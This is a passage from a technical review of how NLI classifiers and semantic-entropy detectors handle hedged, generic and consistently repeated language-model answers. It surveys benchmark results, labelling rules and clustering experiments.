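| Probably X, so it is not probable that not-X | Yes | 57.8% |
| X might be true, so probably X | No | 44.7% |
| Probably X, so certainly X | No | 68.3% |

A premise contradicts a hypothesis when it entails the hypothesis's negation. Inferring "it is not probable that not-X" from "probably X" is therefore equivalent to detecting that "probably X" contradicts "probably not X". This is the closest these tests come to comparing two hedged answers, and 57.8% is only a little better than guessing.

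Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a competent reasoner could dispute this inference. They define "probably" as a probability of at least one half, so at exactly one half, both "probably X" and "probably not X" would be true. The wording may have been a bigger problem, since the plain version of the question contains the double negative "it is not probable that Savir will not be at the party".

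The pooled figures are a poor guide to how a strong model would perform as a judge, because they include models as small as 270 million parameters and average plain questions with negated ones such as "Is it false that...?". Many models also had a fixed preference for "yes" or "no". To expose it, Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", and reported the lower of the two. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%.

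On the plain questions, the same Gemma model accepted 97.7% of valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.2% and 87.0%. These figures cover all the benchmark's inferences, including some that don't involve comparing hedges. The models had to answer immediately, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or reduced wherever possible, so the figures may understate how well a detector using the same models could perform.

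A detector is more likely to prompt its judge model with a plain question, as SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant does. If the judge is a strong model, I expect its labels to be closer to the logical ones than the pooled results suggest.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) documents the opposite error, in which a judge gives too much weight to a hedge. The judges compared answers with a reference answer and marked them correct or incorrect. Llama-3-8B marked 91.4% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct when they had no hedge, but only 53.6% when they had one. Hedging raised its accuracy on incorrect answers from 46.2% to 84.9%, because it rejected hedged answers more often, whether or not they were correct. Hedging affected the larger Llama-3-70B much less, lowering its accuracy on correct answers from 90.1% to 86.5%.

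This task involved grading answers against an unhedged reference answer, not comparing two samples. If a judge like the smaller Llama handled hedged answers the same way in an equivalence-based check, it would count hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer as different.

### Two meanings of neutral

Even a correct neutral label leaves out why the pair is neutral. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) call a pair a "true neutral" if an annotator finds no strong reason to choose either entailment or contradiction, and a "conflicting neutral" if there are strong reasons for both. One of their examples depends on whether two people who are embracing face the same way. They would face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one were hugging the other from behind.

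Annotators also agree least on the neutral label. Nighojkar and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Nie and colleagues, report that neutral is the most common label among pairs where fewer than 80% of annotators agree, and the least common where agreement is perfect.

Their experiment compared four ways of adding a fourth label to SNLI and MultiNLI. Three split one of the usual labels, such as neutral, into high-agreement and low-agreement versions. The other put every low-agreement pair into a single "disagreement" class. They trained five language models on each scheme and measured how well the models told the four classes apart. The "disagreement" class consistently gave the worst results.

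The result is evidence against putting all disagreement in one class, but weaker evidence that there are two kinds of neutral, since splitting entailment or contradiction also beat the "disagreement" class. The annotators' reasons were also inferred from their votes. With a cutoff of 80%, a pair with three votes for neutral and two for entailment counts as low-agreement neutral, even though no annotator labeled it a contradiction.

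The distinction between true and conflicting neutrals still matters for detectors, although both would get the same three-way label. Two dates hedged with "may" are a true neutral pair, because neither date gives a reason to accept or reject the other as a possibility. A vague answer that can be read in two ways may be a conflicting neutral.

*AGSC* (2026), a detector for long answers, uses a different test to divide neutral sentences. It averages the classifier's three probabilities for a sentence over all the samples. If neutral has the highest average, it calculates the gap between the entailment and contradiction averages. It treats the sentence as uncertain and checks its individual facts if the gap is large, and skips the sentence as irrelevant if the gap is small.

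The gap can also be small when samples contradict each other. Suppose three of ten samples clearly entail a sentence, three clearly contradict it and four don't mention the subject. The average probabilities are 0.3 for entailment, 0.3 for contradiction and 0.4 for neutral. Neutral is highest and the gap is zero, so the method skips the sentence even though the samples disagree about it. It would also skip a hedged sentence whose entailment and contradiction probabilities were equally low.

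Sometimes a pair has no settled label because the two sentences may be about different things. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) uses a separate label, "ambiguous", for such pairs. Of 1,143 hand-labelled pairs, 135 were labelled ambiguous and 905 neutral. Generic answers can raise this problem even when they respond to the same question. Two answers of "it depends on several factors" may refer to different factors, which a classifier cannot detect from the matching words alone.

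### Graded labels

Some researchers have replaced the labels with a scale instead of dividing neutral into types. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) proposed steps from "very likely" through "likely" and "possible" to "impossible". In 2020, Chen and colleagues introduced Uncertain Natural Language Inference (UNLI), which uses a continuous scale. For more than 60,000 SNLI pairs, annotators used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise.

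Scoring entailment on a scale could preserve the strength of a hedge. "It was probably 1958" might give "It was 1958" a score of 0.7, and "It may have been 1958" might give it 0.3. With three labels, both pairs are neutral.

Nighojkar and colleagues criticize how UNLI collected and reported its ratings. Each pair got two ratings, with a third if the first two differed by 20% or more, but the dataset contains only the averages. A score near 0.5 could mean that both annotators chose the middle or that they chose opposite ends, so readers can't distinguish true neutrals from conflicting ones. They also found that scores for neutral pairs covered the whole scale, with a cluster near 0, and suggest that annotators didn't know where on the scale to place these pairs. They cite work by Meissner and colleagues in which training on UNLI made models worse at later tasks.

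The spread of scores is less damaging than they suggest. In one of their examples, a singer is performing on stage, and the hypothesis that the singer is on *American Idol* scored 0.01. In another, a boy is in a paddling pool, and the hypothesis that he is cooling off in summer scored 0.89. Both pairs received four votes for neutral and one for contradiction in SNLI. The different scores are what a scale of likelihood should produce, because most singers aren't on *American Idol* and children mostly use paddling pools in summer.

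Other scores are harder to defend. The hypothesis "A man sits on a ledge" scored 0.88 for a premise about a woman sitting on a ledge, although four of five SNLI annotators had called it a contradiction. The averaging problem also remains. UNLI takes its sentences from SNLI, where modal verbs are very rare, so it offers little evidence about whether graded labels would work on hedged answers.

### An experiment on pairs of hedged answers

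No published study appears to have counted the NLI labels given to pairs of hedged answers to the same question. A simple experiment could start with 200 questions whose answers are dates, and two incompatible dates for each question. Researchers would state each date at four levels of confidence: "It was", "It was probably", "I think it was" and "It may have been".

The test would pair every strength as premise with every strength as hypothesis, once with the same date and once with different dates, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 pairs per question and 6,400 in all. It should include the classifiers that existing detectors use as well as current language models, and record the probabilities of all three labels where they are available. People would need to label some of the pairs, since "I think" has no agreed probability.

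Two kinds of pair would be enough to separate the main possibilities.

| Classifier's treatment of hedges | Different dates, both with "may" | Different dates, both with "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the logic | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Ignores the hedge | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Labels every hedged pair neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

Given the HANS results, older classifiers would plausibly ignore the hedge, while the strongest models in the 2026 benchmark may give labels closer to the logically correct ones. A follow-up should test hedged answers sampled from language models. These answers often surround a tentative claim with unhedged background statements, and a classifier could base its label on the background instead of the claim.

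## Counts of labels on real answers

The test pairs described so far came from researchers or templates and had intended labels, but answers sampled from a language model have none. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) points out that such text lies outside a classifier's training domain, so an entailment label doesn't mean exactly the same thing as it does on MultiNLI pairs. Detectors rely on these labels anyway, and several studies have counted them on model-written text. Most of these studies compared model text with something other than a second sample from the same model, and none reports how many of the answers were hedged or generic.

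### Model answers compared with Reddit replies

The largest count comes from Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. The questions are open-ended, such as "What is the least stressful job?", and most have no single right answer. Five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model refused to answer, leaving 11,528 with a median of 14 human replies each.

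BART-large-MNLI, a classifier trained on MultiNLI, then labelled every sentence of a model's answer against every reply to the same question. For each model, this made about 648,000 comparisons of an answer with a reply. The researchers first averaged the label shares within each question so that threads with hundreds of replies would not dominate.

They also built a baseline by pairing each question's replies with a model's answer to a different question. The baseline row is an average over the five models.

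| Model | Mean words per answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 2.2% | 76.1% | 21.8% |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 2.3% | 74.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 1.9% | 70.3% | 27.8% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 3.6% | 60.5% | 35.9% |
| Randomly matched pairs | | 0.5% | 75.6% | 23.9% |

Neutral is the most common label for every model, as expected if the first claim is true. But it is just as common when the answer and the reply are about different things, so its frequency here is weak evidence of how the answers were worded.

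The baseline casts more doubt on the contradiction label. The classifier found a contradiction in almost a quarter of comparisons between mismatched texts, such as an answer about breakfast pastries and a reply about video games, which can hardly contradict each other. For Mistral and Granite, contradictions were slightly rarer between an answer and the replies to its own question than between mismatched texts. Entailment was rare everywhere, but between an answer and the replies to its own question it occurred at roughly four to seven times its baseline rate.

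People rarely see contradictions in unrelated sentences. For *InferES* (2022), a Spanish NLI corpus, researchers made neutral pairs automatically by combining sentences that were not written for each other, often on the same topic. They checked 240 of these pairs by hand and found one contradiction (0.4%) and two entailments. The language and the kind of text differ from Reddit's, but those differences probably don't explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.4% and 23.9%. The classifier's training is a likelier explanation. MultiNLI's writers composed each hypothesis with its premise in front of them, so the classifier saw few unrelated pairs and may treat an unexpected subject as a contradiction.

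Some of the contradictions between matched texts are also harmless. When asked which app or site it had been using just before Reddit, Qwen answered Facebook. A person who answered "YouTube" would be describing a different occasion, so both answers could be true.

Qwen and Falcon have the highest contradiction rates and write the shortest answers. Mistral has the lowest rate. Asked for the best Pop-Tart flavour, it recommended strawberry, then added that the choice depends on personal taste and named two alternatives. The table can't show whether noncommittal answers attract fewer contradictions, because answer length also varies between models, and an answer with more sentences has more chances to include neutral ones. Short answers might also draw more contradictions from unrelated replies, which an averaged baseline would not show. In that case, part of Qwen's excess of 12 percentage points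 over the baseline is an artefact.

In a contradiction-based check, a moderate contradiction score may not reflect a real contradiction. Samples from one model at least address the same question, so the false-alarm rate among them could be well below 24%. Krishnappa and colleagues didn't measure that rate, and they advise caution about the contradiction figures because the classifier was used out of domain.

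### How the comparison text changes the counts

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the project, used the same classifier to compare each whole answer with a single Llama-3.1-8B summary of the replies. Across four models, 86% to 90% of pairs were neutral, 4% to 7% were contradictions and 3% to 9% were entailments. For the two models that appear in both versions, the contradiction rate was much lower against summaries than against individual replies (4.3% and 21.8% for Mistral, 5.5% and 27.8% for Llama).

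The summaries probably account for part of the difference. One of them reports that people had "varied preferences for either morning or evening showers", which leaves almost nothing for an answer to contradict. That summary is generic in the sense used here, and neither version comes closer to testing a generic text. The later version also split answers into sentences and used many references instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries.

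The earlier version took the low contradiction rate as a sign that models seldom conflict with human consensus. It had no random baseline, so it couldn't show whether the rate was low because models agreed with the reference text or because the text was hard to contradict.

Neutral labels can be misread in a similar way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) used BART-large-MNLI to compare 400 model answers about disease outbreaks with passages from authoritative sources. The labels were 61.5% neutral, 32.8% contradiction and 5.8% entailment. Hasan attributes the neutral majority to the models' hedged style but did not measure hedging.

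The breakdown by model counts against that explanation. GPT-4, whose style Hasan describes as assertive, had no entailments and 38% contradictions. The remaining 62% were neutral, almost exactly the average. Nighojkar and colleagues note that neutral is often a catch-all for whatever is neither entailment nor contradiction, and off-topic text, extra detail and missing detail all get that label, as hedges do.

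### Conflicts hidden under the neutral label

Some of the pairs in the catch-all are real conflicts. *ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) measured how many, using passages generated by Llama 3 70B. The model invented alternative answers to questions from two public datasets, then wrote a passage supporting each one. A pair of passages was labelled conflicting if they supported different answers and non-conflicting if they supported the same answer. Short passages had about 26 words and long ones about 78. Human annotators agreed with the automatic labels on 92% of a sample of 200 pairs.

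The researchers tested two sizes of DeBERTa, each with two rules for turning three probabilities into a yes or no:

- The "Max" rule reports a conflict only if contradiction is more probable than both entailment and neutral.
- The "C>E" rule reports a conflict if contradiction is more probable than entailment, however probable neutral is.

C>E makes the same decision as SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant with a single sample and an alarm threshold of 0.5, since that variant also ignores the neutral label.

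Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that are reported. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, and is approximate because both are averages over two datasets.

| Classifier | Passages | Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | Short | Max | 96.6% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
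| DeBERTa xlarge | Short | C>E | 95.6% | 82.3% | 3.8 |
| DeBERTa xlarge | Long | Max | 98.8% | 42.5% | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa xlarge | Long | C>E | 98.3% | 54.8% | 0.9 |
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge | Short | Max | 96.8% | 71.9% | 2.4 |
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge | Short | C>E | 86.0% | 91.9% | 15.0 |
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge | Long | Max | 98.9% | 62.5% | 0.7 |
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge | Long | C>E | 93.1% | 88.8% | 6.6 |

Under the Max rule, both classifiers were nearly always right when they flagged a conflict, but they missed many conflicts, especially in long passages, and the smaller one missed more than half.

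The gain from switching rules comes entirely from pairs where neutral was the most probable label and contradiction was more probable than entailment. For the larger classifier on long passages, these pairs made up 26% of all the real conflicts. So the relative probabilities of entailment and contradiction are informative even when neutral is the most probable label, at least for this classifier and this kind of text. The smaller classifier recovered only 12%, and it rated entailment at least as probable as contradiction on 45% of the long conflicts.

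The increase in false alarms varies just as much. On long passages, the larger classifier caught about 26 more conflicts per 100 and raised about six more false alarms, which is worthwhile for most purposes. On short passages, it caught 20 more conflicts and raised 12 or 13 more false alarms. Most sampled answers in question-answering experiments are short.

Surrounding detail seems to be one reason classifiers label conflicts neutral. When Cheng and colleagues changed a passage to support a different answer but kept the rest of the wording, the larger classifier caught 81.9% of the conflicts with the original under the Max rule. It caught 67.2% when the two passages had been written independently. A classifier might therefore miss conflicts in a hedged answer padded with background because of both the hedge and the padding.

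These tests contain almost no generic text because the researchers filtered it out. They discarded any passage from which an NLI classifier or a language model could not derive the intended answer. Of 100 rejected examples they examined, 45 lacked necessary information and 24 missed the point, and the NLI filter had labelled both kinds neutral. One rejected passage was supposed to name a zoo in Seattle but instead praised its "variety of exhibits". This resembles what a model writes when it has no specific answer, and the published recall figures don't cover such text. The researchers also didn't ask for tentative passages, so the 26% figure shouldn't be applied to hedged answers.

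### Pairs of sampled answers

Two studies from 2026 applied NLI classifiers, as a detector does, to answers sampled from one model for the same question. Neither published a full count of the three labels.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit of answer clustering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 100 factual questions ten times each, and DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge grouped the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy. Another language model, Claude 4.5, then judged whether each cluster held only equivalent answers and whether different clusters differed in meaning. The clustering accuracy in this audit was 94%.

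Most of the remaining 6% involved noncommittal answers. The classifier had put responses such as wordy refusals and replies beginning "I am not sure, but..." into separate clusters, although they conveyed the same lack of information. The extra clusters raise semantic entropy, which goes against the second claim, at least for this kind of reply. The higher score is arguably right even though the clustering is wrong.

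The audit gives no count of the noncommittal answers, so the classifier could have split nearly all of them or only a few. Replies that begin "I am not sure, but..." may also go on to make different guesses, in which case separate clusters would be correct. The audit doesn't mention generic answers such as "some time in the twentieth century".

Answers can also fail to entail each other when none of them is hedged. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of a set of factual questions, kept those already marked correct, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair consisted of "Charles Darwin." and a sentence saying that he wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 such pairs, the average probability of entailment in the two directions was 0.291.

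The explanation offered, that the longer answer's extra detail blocks entailment in one direction, is incomplete. If the long answers reliably entailed the short ones, the average would be at least 0.5 even if the other direction scored zero. The average was 0.291, so the long-to-short direction scored no higher than 0.58. Bare names may also lower the score, since a name alone isn't a sentence and asserts nothing.

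The pairs were chosen to be as different in length as possible, so 0.291 is not typical of sampled answers. Even so, if researchers found few mutual entailments among hedged answers, they would need to compare them with definite answers of similar length before attributing the result to hedging.

### How benchmarks label vague answers

NLI labels determine a detector's score, but its measured accuracy also depends on which answers are labeled wrong in the benchmark. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines these benchmark labels. Three small open-weight models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator labeled all 900 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or included a specific, checkable claim that was false. Answering "I am not sure" to a question about France's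 capital therefore did not count as a hallucination.

The researchers gave language-model judges the same criterion and an explicit rule that a wrong but vague answer is incorrect without being a hallucination. The judges are told to check whether the core answer conflicts with the reference before checking whether it expresses uncertainty, so a hedged answer such as "It may have been March 22, 1958" would probably count as a hallucination when the right date is December 1, while "In the twentieth century" would not.

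Other benchmarks would mark the generic answer "In the twentieth century" wrong when the expected answer is "December 1, 1958". Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected answer, and a century doesn't mean the same as a date. Several later benchmarks use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and require a score above 0.3 or 0.5. The generic answer would score 0 because it shares no words with the expected one.

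In an invented example, semantic entropy gives two right answers scores of 0.33 and 1.23, and two wrong answers scores of 0.61 and 2.30. Two more questions produce vague answers, which score 0 if all the samples fall into one cluster, or 2.30 if each sample forms its own cluster.

| Benchmark's treatment of the two vague answers | AUROC if both score 0 | AUROC if both score 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Not hallucinations | 0.88 | 0.50 |
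| Wrong | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Excluded | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The detector and its scores are identical within each column. When the vague answers all agree, the detector looks good if they are labeled harmless and worse than guessing if they are labeled wrong. When the classifier splits them up, labeling them wrong gives the better result. Excluding them, as Li and colleagues did with abstentions, gives a stable figure that doesn't measure how the detector handles vague answers.

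Real benchmarks may contain a smaller share of vague answers than this, but the choice of rule still changes many labels. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the 900 answers under the rule above and under a stricter one, which counts any claim the reference doesn't support as a hallucination. The two rules gave different labels to about 30% of the answers with one prompt layout and 34% with the other. An NLI classifier applying the strict rule did worst, flagging 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted.

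Many of the accepted answers added true details that a short reference lacked, and removing such additions cut the strict rule's false-positive rate from 53% to 23%. Vague answers are therefore probably not the main reason for those shifts. The researchers didn't count vague answers separately, so the effect of the vagueness rule alone is unmeasured.

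## Experiments on sampled answers that all agree

Several experiments have measured how often a model's sampled answers all agree and how often agreeing answers are wrong. None sorted the agreeing answers by content.

### What the original evaluations covered

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on passages, averaging 185 tokens, that GPT-3 wrote when prompted with "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and a name. To avoid very obscure subjects, they drew the 238 names at random from the longest fifth of a set of Wikipedia biographies. Because the annotators graded only accuracy, a vague but true sentence, such as "She held several positions during her career", would have counted as accurate. Encyclopedia prose seldom hedges, so the test is weak evidence about hedged sentences.

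Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across six open-weight models and five question sets, with 400 test questions per set. The next-best method, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true after seeing other samples, averaged 0.698. Farquhar and colleagues told the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. The questions covered trivia, biomedicine, web searches, arithmetic, and reading comprehension without the passage. Most have one short answer, which leaves little room for a reply such as "it depends on several factors".

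Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot catch consistent errors, but they left those errors in the test. Any wrong answer counted as an error, including a misconception that the model repeated in all ten samples, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Semantic entropy also beat a classifier trained on the models' internal activations, even though the classifier could in principle recognise consistent errors too. They infer that confabulations are a main source of mistakes. This inference is weak, because the classifier had only 400 training examples per question set and may have done badly for other reasons.

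Neither evaluation separates hedged or generic answers from the rest.

### Ten samples in one cluster

Liu's 790 questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The answers were up to 40 tokens long, and Liu grouped them in two ways. The main method lists every pair of adjacent characters in each answer and merges two answers if they have at least 40% of their combined pairs in common. This method gave the 40% single-cluster rate. The second method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and merges answers with similar embeddings. It put all ten answers in one cluster on 79% of the questions.

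Drawing more samples made little difference. The rate under the main method was 46.3% with three samples, 41.9% with five, and 40.0% with either seven or ten. In a smaller test with five samples for each of 50 questions, Liu raised the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5, which gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen, and the rate fell from 62% to 38%.

Semantic entropy is no better than guessing on the single-cluster questions, but it could still be useful overall if agreeing answers were right more often than the others. On TruthfulQA, a language-model judge marked 54.6% of the answers correct, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.572 on the questions with several clusters and 0.548 on the full set. These figures imply that the model was right only slightly more often when all ten samples agreed (about 57% of questions) than when they did not (about 53%).

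Both percentages are approximate, partly because the judge was a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. On 175 questions where TruthfulQA's reference answers gave a clear verdict, the judge agreed with that verdict 77% of the time.

Liu also measured token entropy, which needs only one answer. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at each step, averaged over the answer. On the single-cluster questions its AUROC was 0.603, so even when a model gives the same answer ten times, its token probabilities can still carry some information about whether the answer is right.

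That information is weak and may be absent in some models. When Liu compared three models on the same 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.622 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.537 for Qwen3-4B and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B, the last of which is no better than guessing. The score also varied with the grading method. In the main run, it was 0.571 overall when Liu graded answers by word overlap and 0.599 with the judge. On school maths problems, token entropy did better, at 0.724, but answer length alone scored 0.849.

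### Character pairs, embeddings and entailment

Neither of Liu's two main groupings checks entailment. "Mark Bils was born in 1958" and "Mark Bils was born in 1961" contradict each other, but they share 84% of their character pairs, so the main method would merge them. It would separate "some time in the twentieth century" from "during the 1900s", which mean the same thing but share only 18%.

Liu calls the main method conservative because it puts all of a question's answers in one cluster less often than embeddings do. Liu also grouped Qwen3-14B's answers to the first 200 questions by two-way entailment, using three sizes of DeBERTa classifier, and this produced single clusters much less often than either method.

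| Grouping method | Questions with one cluster | Mean clusters per question |
|---|---|---|
| Character pairs | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| DeBERTa-v3 large | 9.0% | 4.68 |
| DeBERTa-v3 base | 6.0% | 5.44 |
| DeBERTa-v3 xsmall | 6.5% | 5.42 |

For an entailment-based detector, the relevant rate on these answers is 6–9%, rather than 40% or 79%. It might be lower with the usual clustering algorithm, which compares each new answer with only the first member of a cluster. Liu's version puts A, B and C together if A matches B and B matches C.

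Semantic entropy still did badly with these groupings. Its AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.512, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.59 for the large classifier. Liu blames the uniformity of the answers and notes that a classifier six times larger did no better. But the classifiers found at least two clusters on more than 90% of the questions, so scores tied at zero can't explain most of the failure. The scores varied between questions but were almost unrelated to correctness.

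Liu's other explanation is that the classifiers put paraphrases in separate clusters. On 30 questions where the embeddings had produced a single cluster, DeBERTa found mutual entailment in only 19.0% of pairs, compared with 9.2% on 20 questions with several clusters. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model said in all ten samples that they pass through harmlessly, but added different details. This fits the low entailment scores between short and long correct answers about Charles Darwin. The 19.0% could also be low because the embeddings merged answers that differ in meaning, and human labels for the pairs are needed to tell which happened.

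The embedding result also depends heavily on how similar two answers must be before they merge. On 200 questions, the share whose answers all fell into one cluster was 95.5% at a similarity threshold of 0.70, 71.5% at 0.85 and 18.0% at 0.95. For the full 790 questions, Liu reports rates that rise with the threshold, from 60% at 0.80 to 92% at 0.90. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so the share can't rise, and the second set of figures must contain an error.

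### Preference training and differences between models

Liu argues that preference training causes the agreement. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it to favour answers that people or other models prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this last stage. Liu compared models at different stages of training on the same 200 questions, grouping the answers by character pairs.

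| Model | Stage | Questions with one cluster | Mean clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pretraining only | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fully trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fully trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Fully trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr version) | Pretraining only | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr version) | Example answers | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr version) | Example answers, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
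| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3 version) | Pretraining only | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3 version) | Example answers | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3 version) | Example answers, then DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Something in Qwen's later training almost certainly causes the large difference between the two Qwen models. The evidence that DPO is responsible is much weaker. In the Zephyr version, DPO raised the number of single-cluster questions from three to eight out of 200, and the mean number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each of the two stages. In the Tulu 3 version, the last stage produced one single-cluster question and slightly increased the mean number of clusters. Qwen's developers have not published an intermediate version, so outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on the model with the strongest effect.

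The grouping method may also exaggerate the contrast. Pretrained models tend to ramble, and ten rambling answers can mean the same thing but share few character pairs. Liu read some of the pretrained Qwen model's answers and reported that they were factually meaningful, but did not publish an entailment-based count for them.

A similar doubt applies to the spread between model families, from 0.5% to 28.5%. Mistral-7B's answers formed a single cluster on only 1.0% of questions when grouped by character pairs. When Liu grouped its answers to 50 questions by embeddings instead, the rate was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. Mistral may vary its wording more than Qwen does while repeating the same content. The ranking of families could therefore change if answers were grouped by meaning, and Liu has not published entailment-based rates for all the families.

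### Small models and short answers

Liu ran models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits per weight. Both Qwen models in the comparison had the same compression, so compression alone can't explain the difference between them, but it could still affect the rates. Liu tested Mistral-7B on 30 questions at four and eight bits per weight. With a character-pair threshold of 0.6, the share of questions with one cluster was 63.3% at four bits and 26.7% at eight. With a threshold of 0.7, it was 6.7% (two questions) at both.

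Liu concludes from the second result that compression has little effect. The first result suggests the opposite, and it also seems inconsistent with the 1.0% that Mistral-7B scored at the looser threshold of 0.4.

The single-cluster rate also falls as the limit on answer length rises. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate by character pairs was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200. Part of the drop occurs simply because longer texts have more room to differ in wording.

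A later run with 200-token answers covered 200 questions and gave a rate of 33.5%. Liu presents it as a larger replication showing that the effect persists, but it used Mistral-7B instead of Qwen3-14B and embeddings instead of character pairs. Because of these differences, comparing the two runs can't show how much agreement remains in long answers. The paper's abstract also contrasts the 33.5% with 0% for a pretrained model, which comes from the character-pair method.

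In another test, semantic entropy with a DeBERTa classifier reached an AUROC of 0.639 on long answers from Mistral-7B, better than its near-chance result on short answers from Qwen. The two tests used different models and different answer lengths, so either could explain the improvement.

### What the agreeing answers said

Liu did not sort the single-cluster questions by type of answer. Liu gives two examples, both specific. One is the answer about watermelon seeds, and the other, from a different question set, is the answer to "What language does Cuba speak?" A well-informed model should give consistent answers to the Cuba question, so the single-cluster rate is not a failure rate.

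Liu has published the raw results and the cluster assignments for every question, so other researchers could sort the answers. The main run has about 316 single-cluster questions, few enough to label by hand. The second claim would explain little of the failure on TruthfulQA if most of the wrong answers contain a specific misconception, and more if many are statements that are true of almost any case. Liu also used the presence of hedging phrases as an input to a separate classifier that predicts errors, but did not report how common the phrases were.

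TruthfulQA is awkward for studying generic errors because it sometimes counts a noncommittal answer as correct. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example "Who is the most interesting man in the world?", for which the correct option is that people would disagree. Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeatedly chose Jonathan Goldsmith, an actor who played a character with that title in advertisements. A model that answered "opinions differ" ten times would be correct and have a semantic entropy of zero.

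### Consistent answers that are wrong

Semantic entropy also performs poorly on TruthfulQA outside Liu's set-up. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.55 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for GPT-2, 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and 0.60 for GPT-2 Medium. It attributes these results to misconceptions that the models assert with confidence, and does not mention generic answers. Semantic entropy did about as badly on the two GPT-2 models, which had no preference training, as on the other two. Preference training therefore can't be necessary for the failure, although GPT-2 is so weak that its answers may vary for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

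In the same tests, classifiers trained on labelled examples of the models' internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The answers they classified came from the dataset, not from the models.

Ganesh and colleagues measured consistency directly, using multiple-choice questions. They put each question to a model many times while varying something that should not matter, such as the order of the options or of the worked examples in the prompt. They counted a question as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

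One medical question in the experiments concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Two Llama 3 models both chose the wrong drug when asked once. The pretrained model changed its choice when the order of the options changed, while the instruction-tuned model always chose tetracycline, which is risky in pregnancy. A benchmark that uses each question once would count an error for both models, but a detector that compares answers could catch only the pretrained model's error.

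A model's accuracy on a benchmark did not determine its consistency. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, but changing the prompt altered the first model's choice on 61% of the questions and the second's on 31%. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while inconsistent errors were far more common on Med-HALT. Semantic entropy's results should therefore depend on which kind of error is more common in a benchmark, and TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for it.

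Ganesh and colleagues then examined whether four detection scores respond to the correctness of answers or to their consistency. For each of 16 models, they averaged each score separately over correct and incorrect answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across models. They repeated the test for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table gives the p-values. A low value means that such a difference would rarely arise by chance.

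| Benchmark | What separates the two groups | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Correctness | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA | Consistency | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
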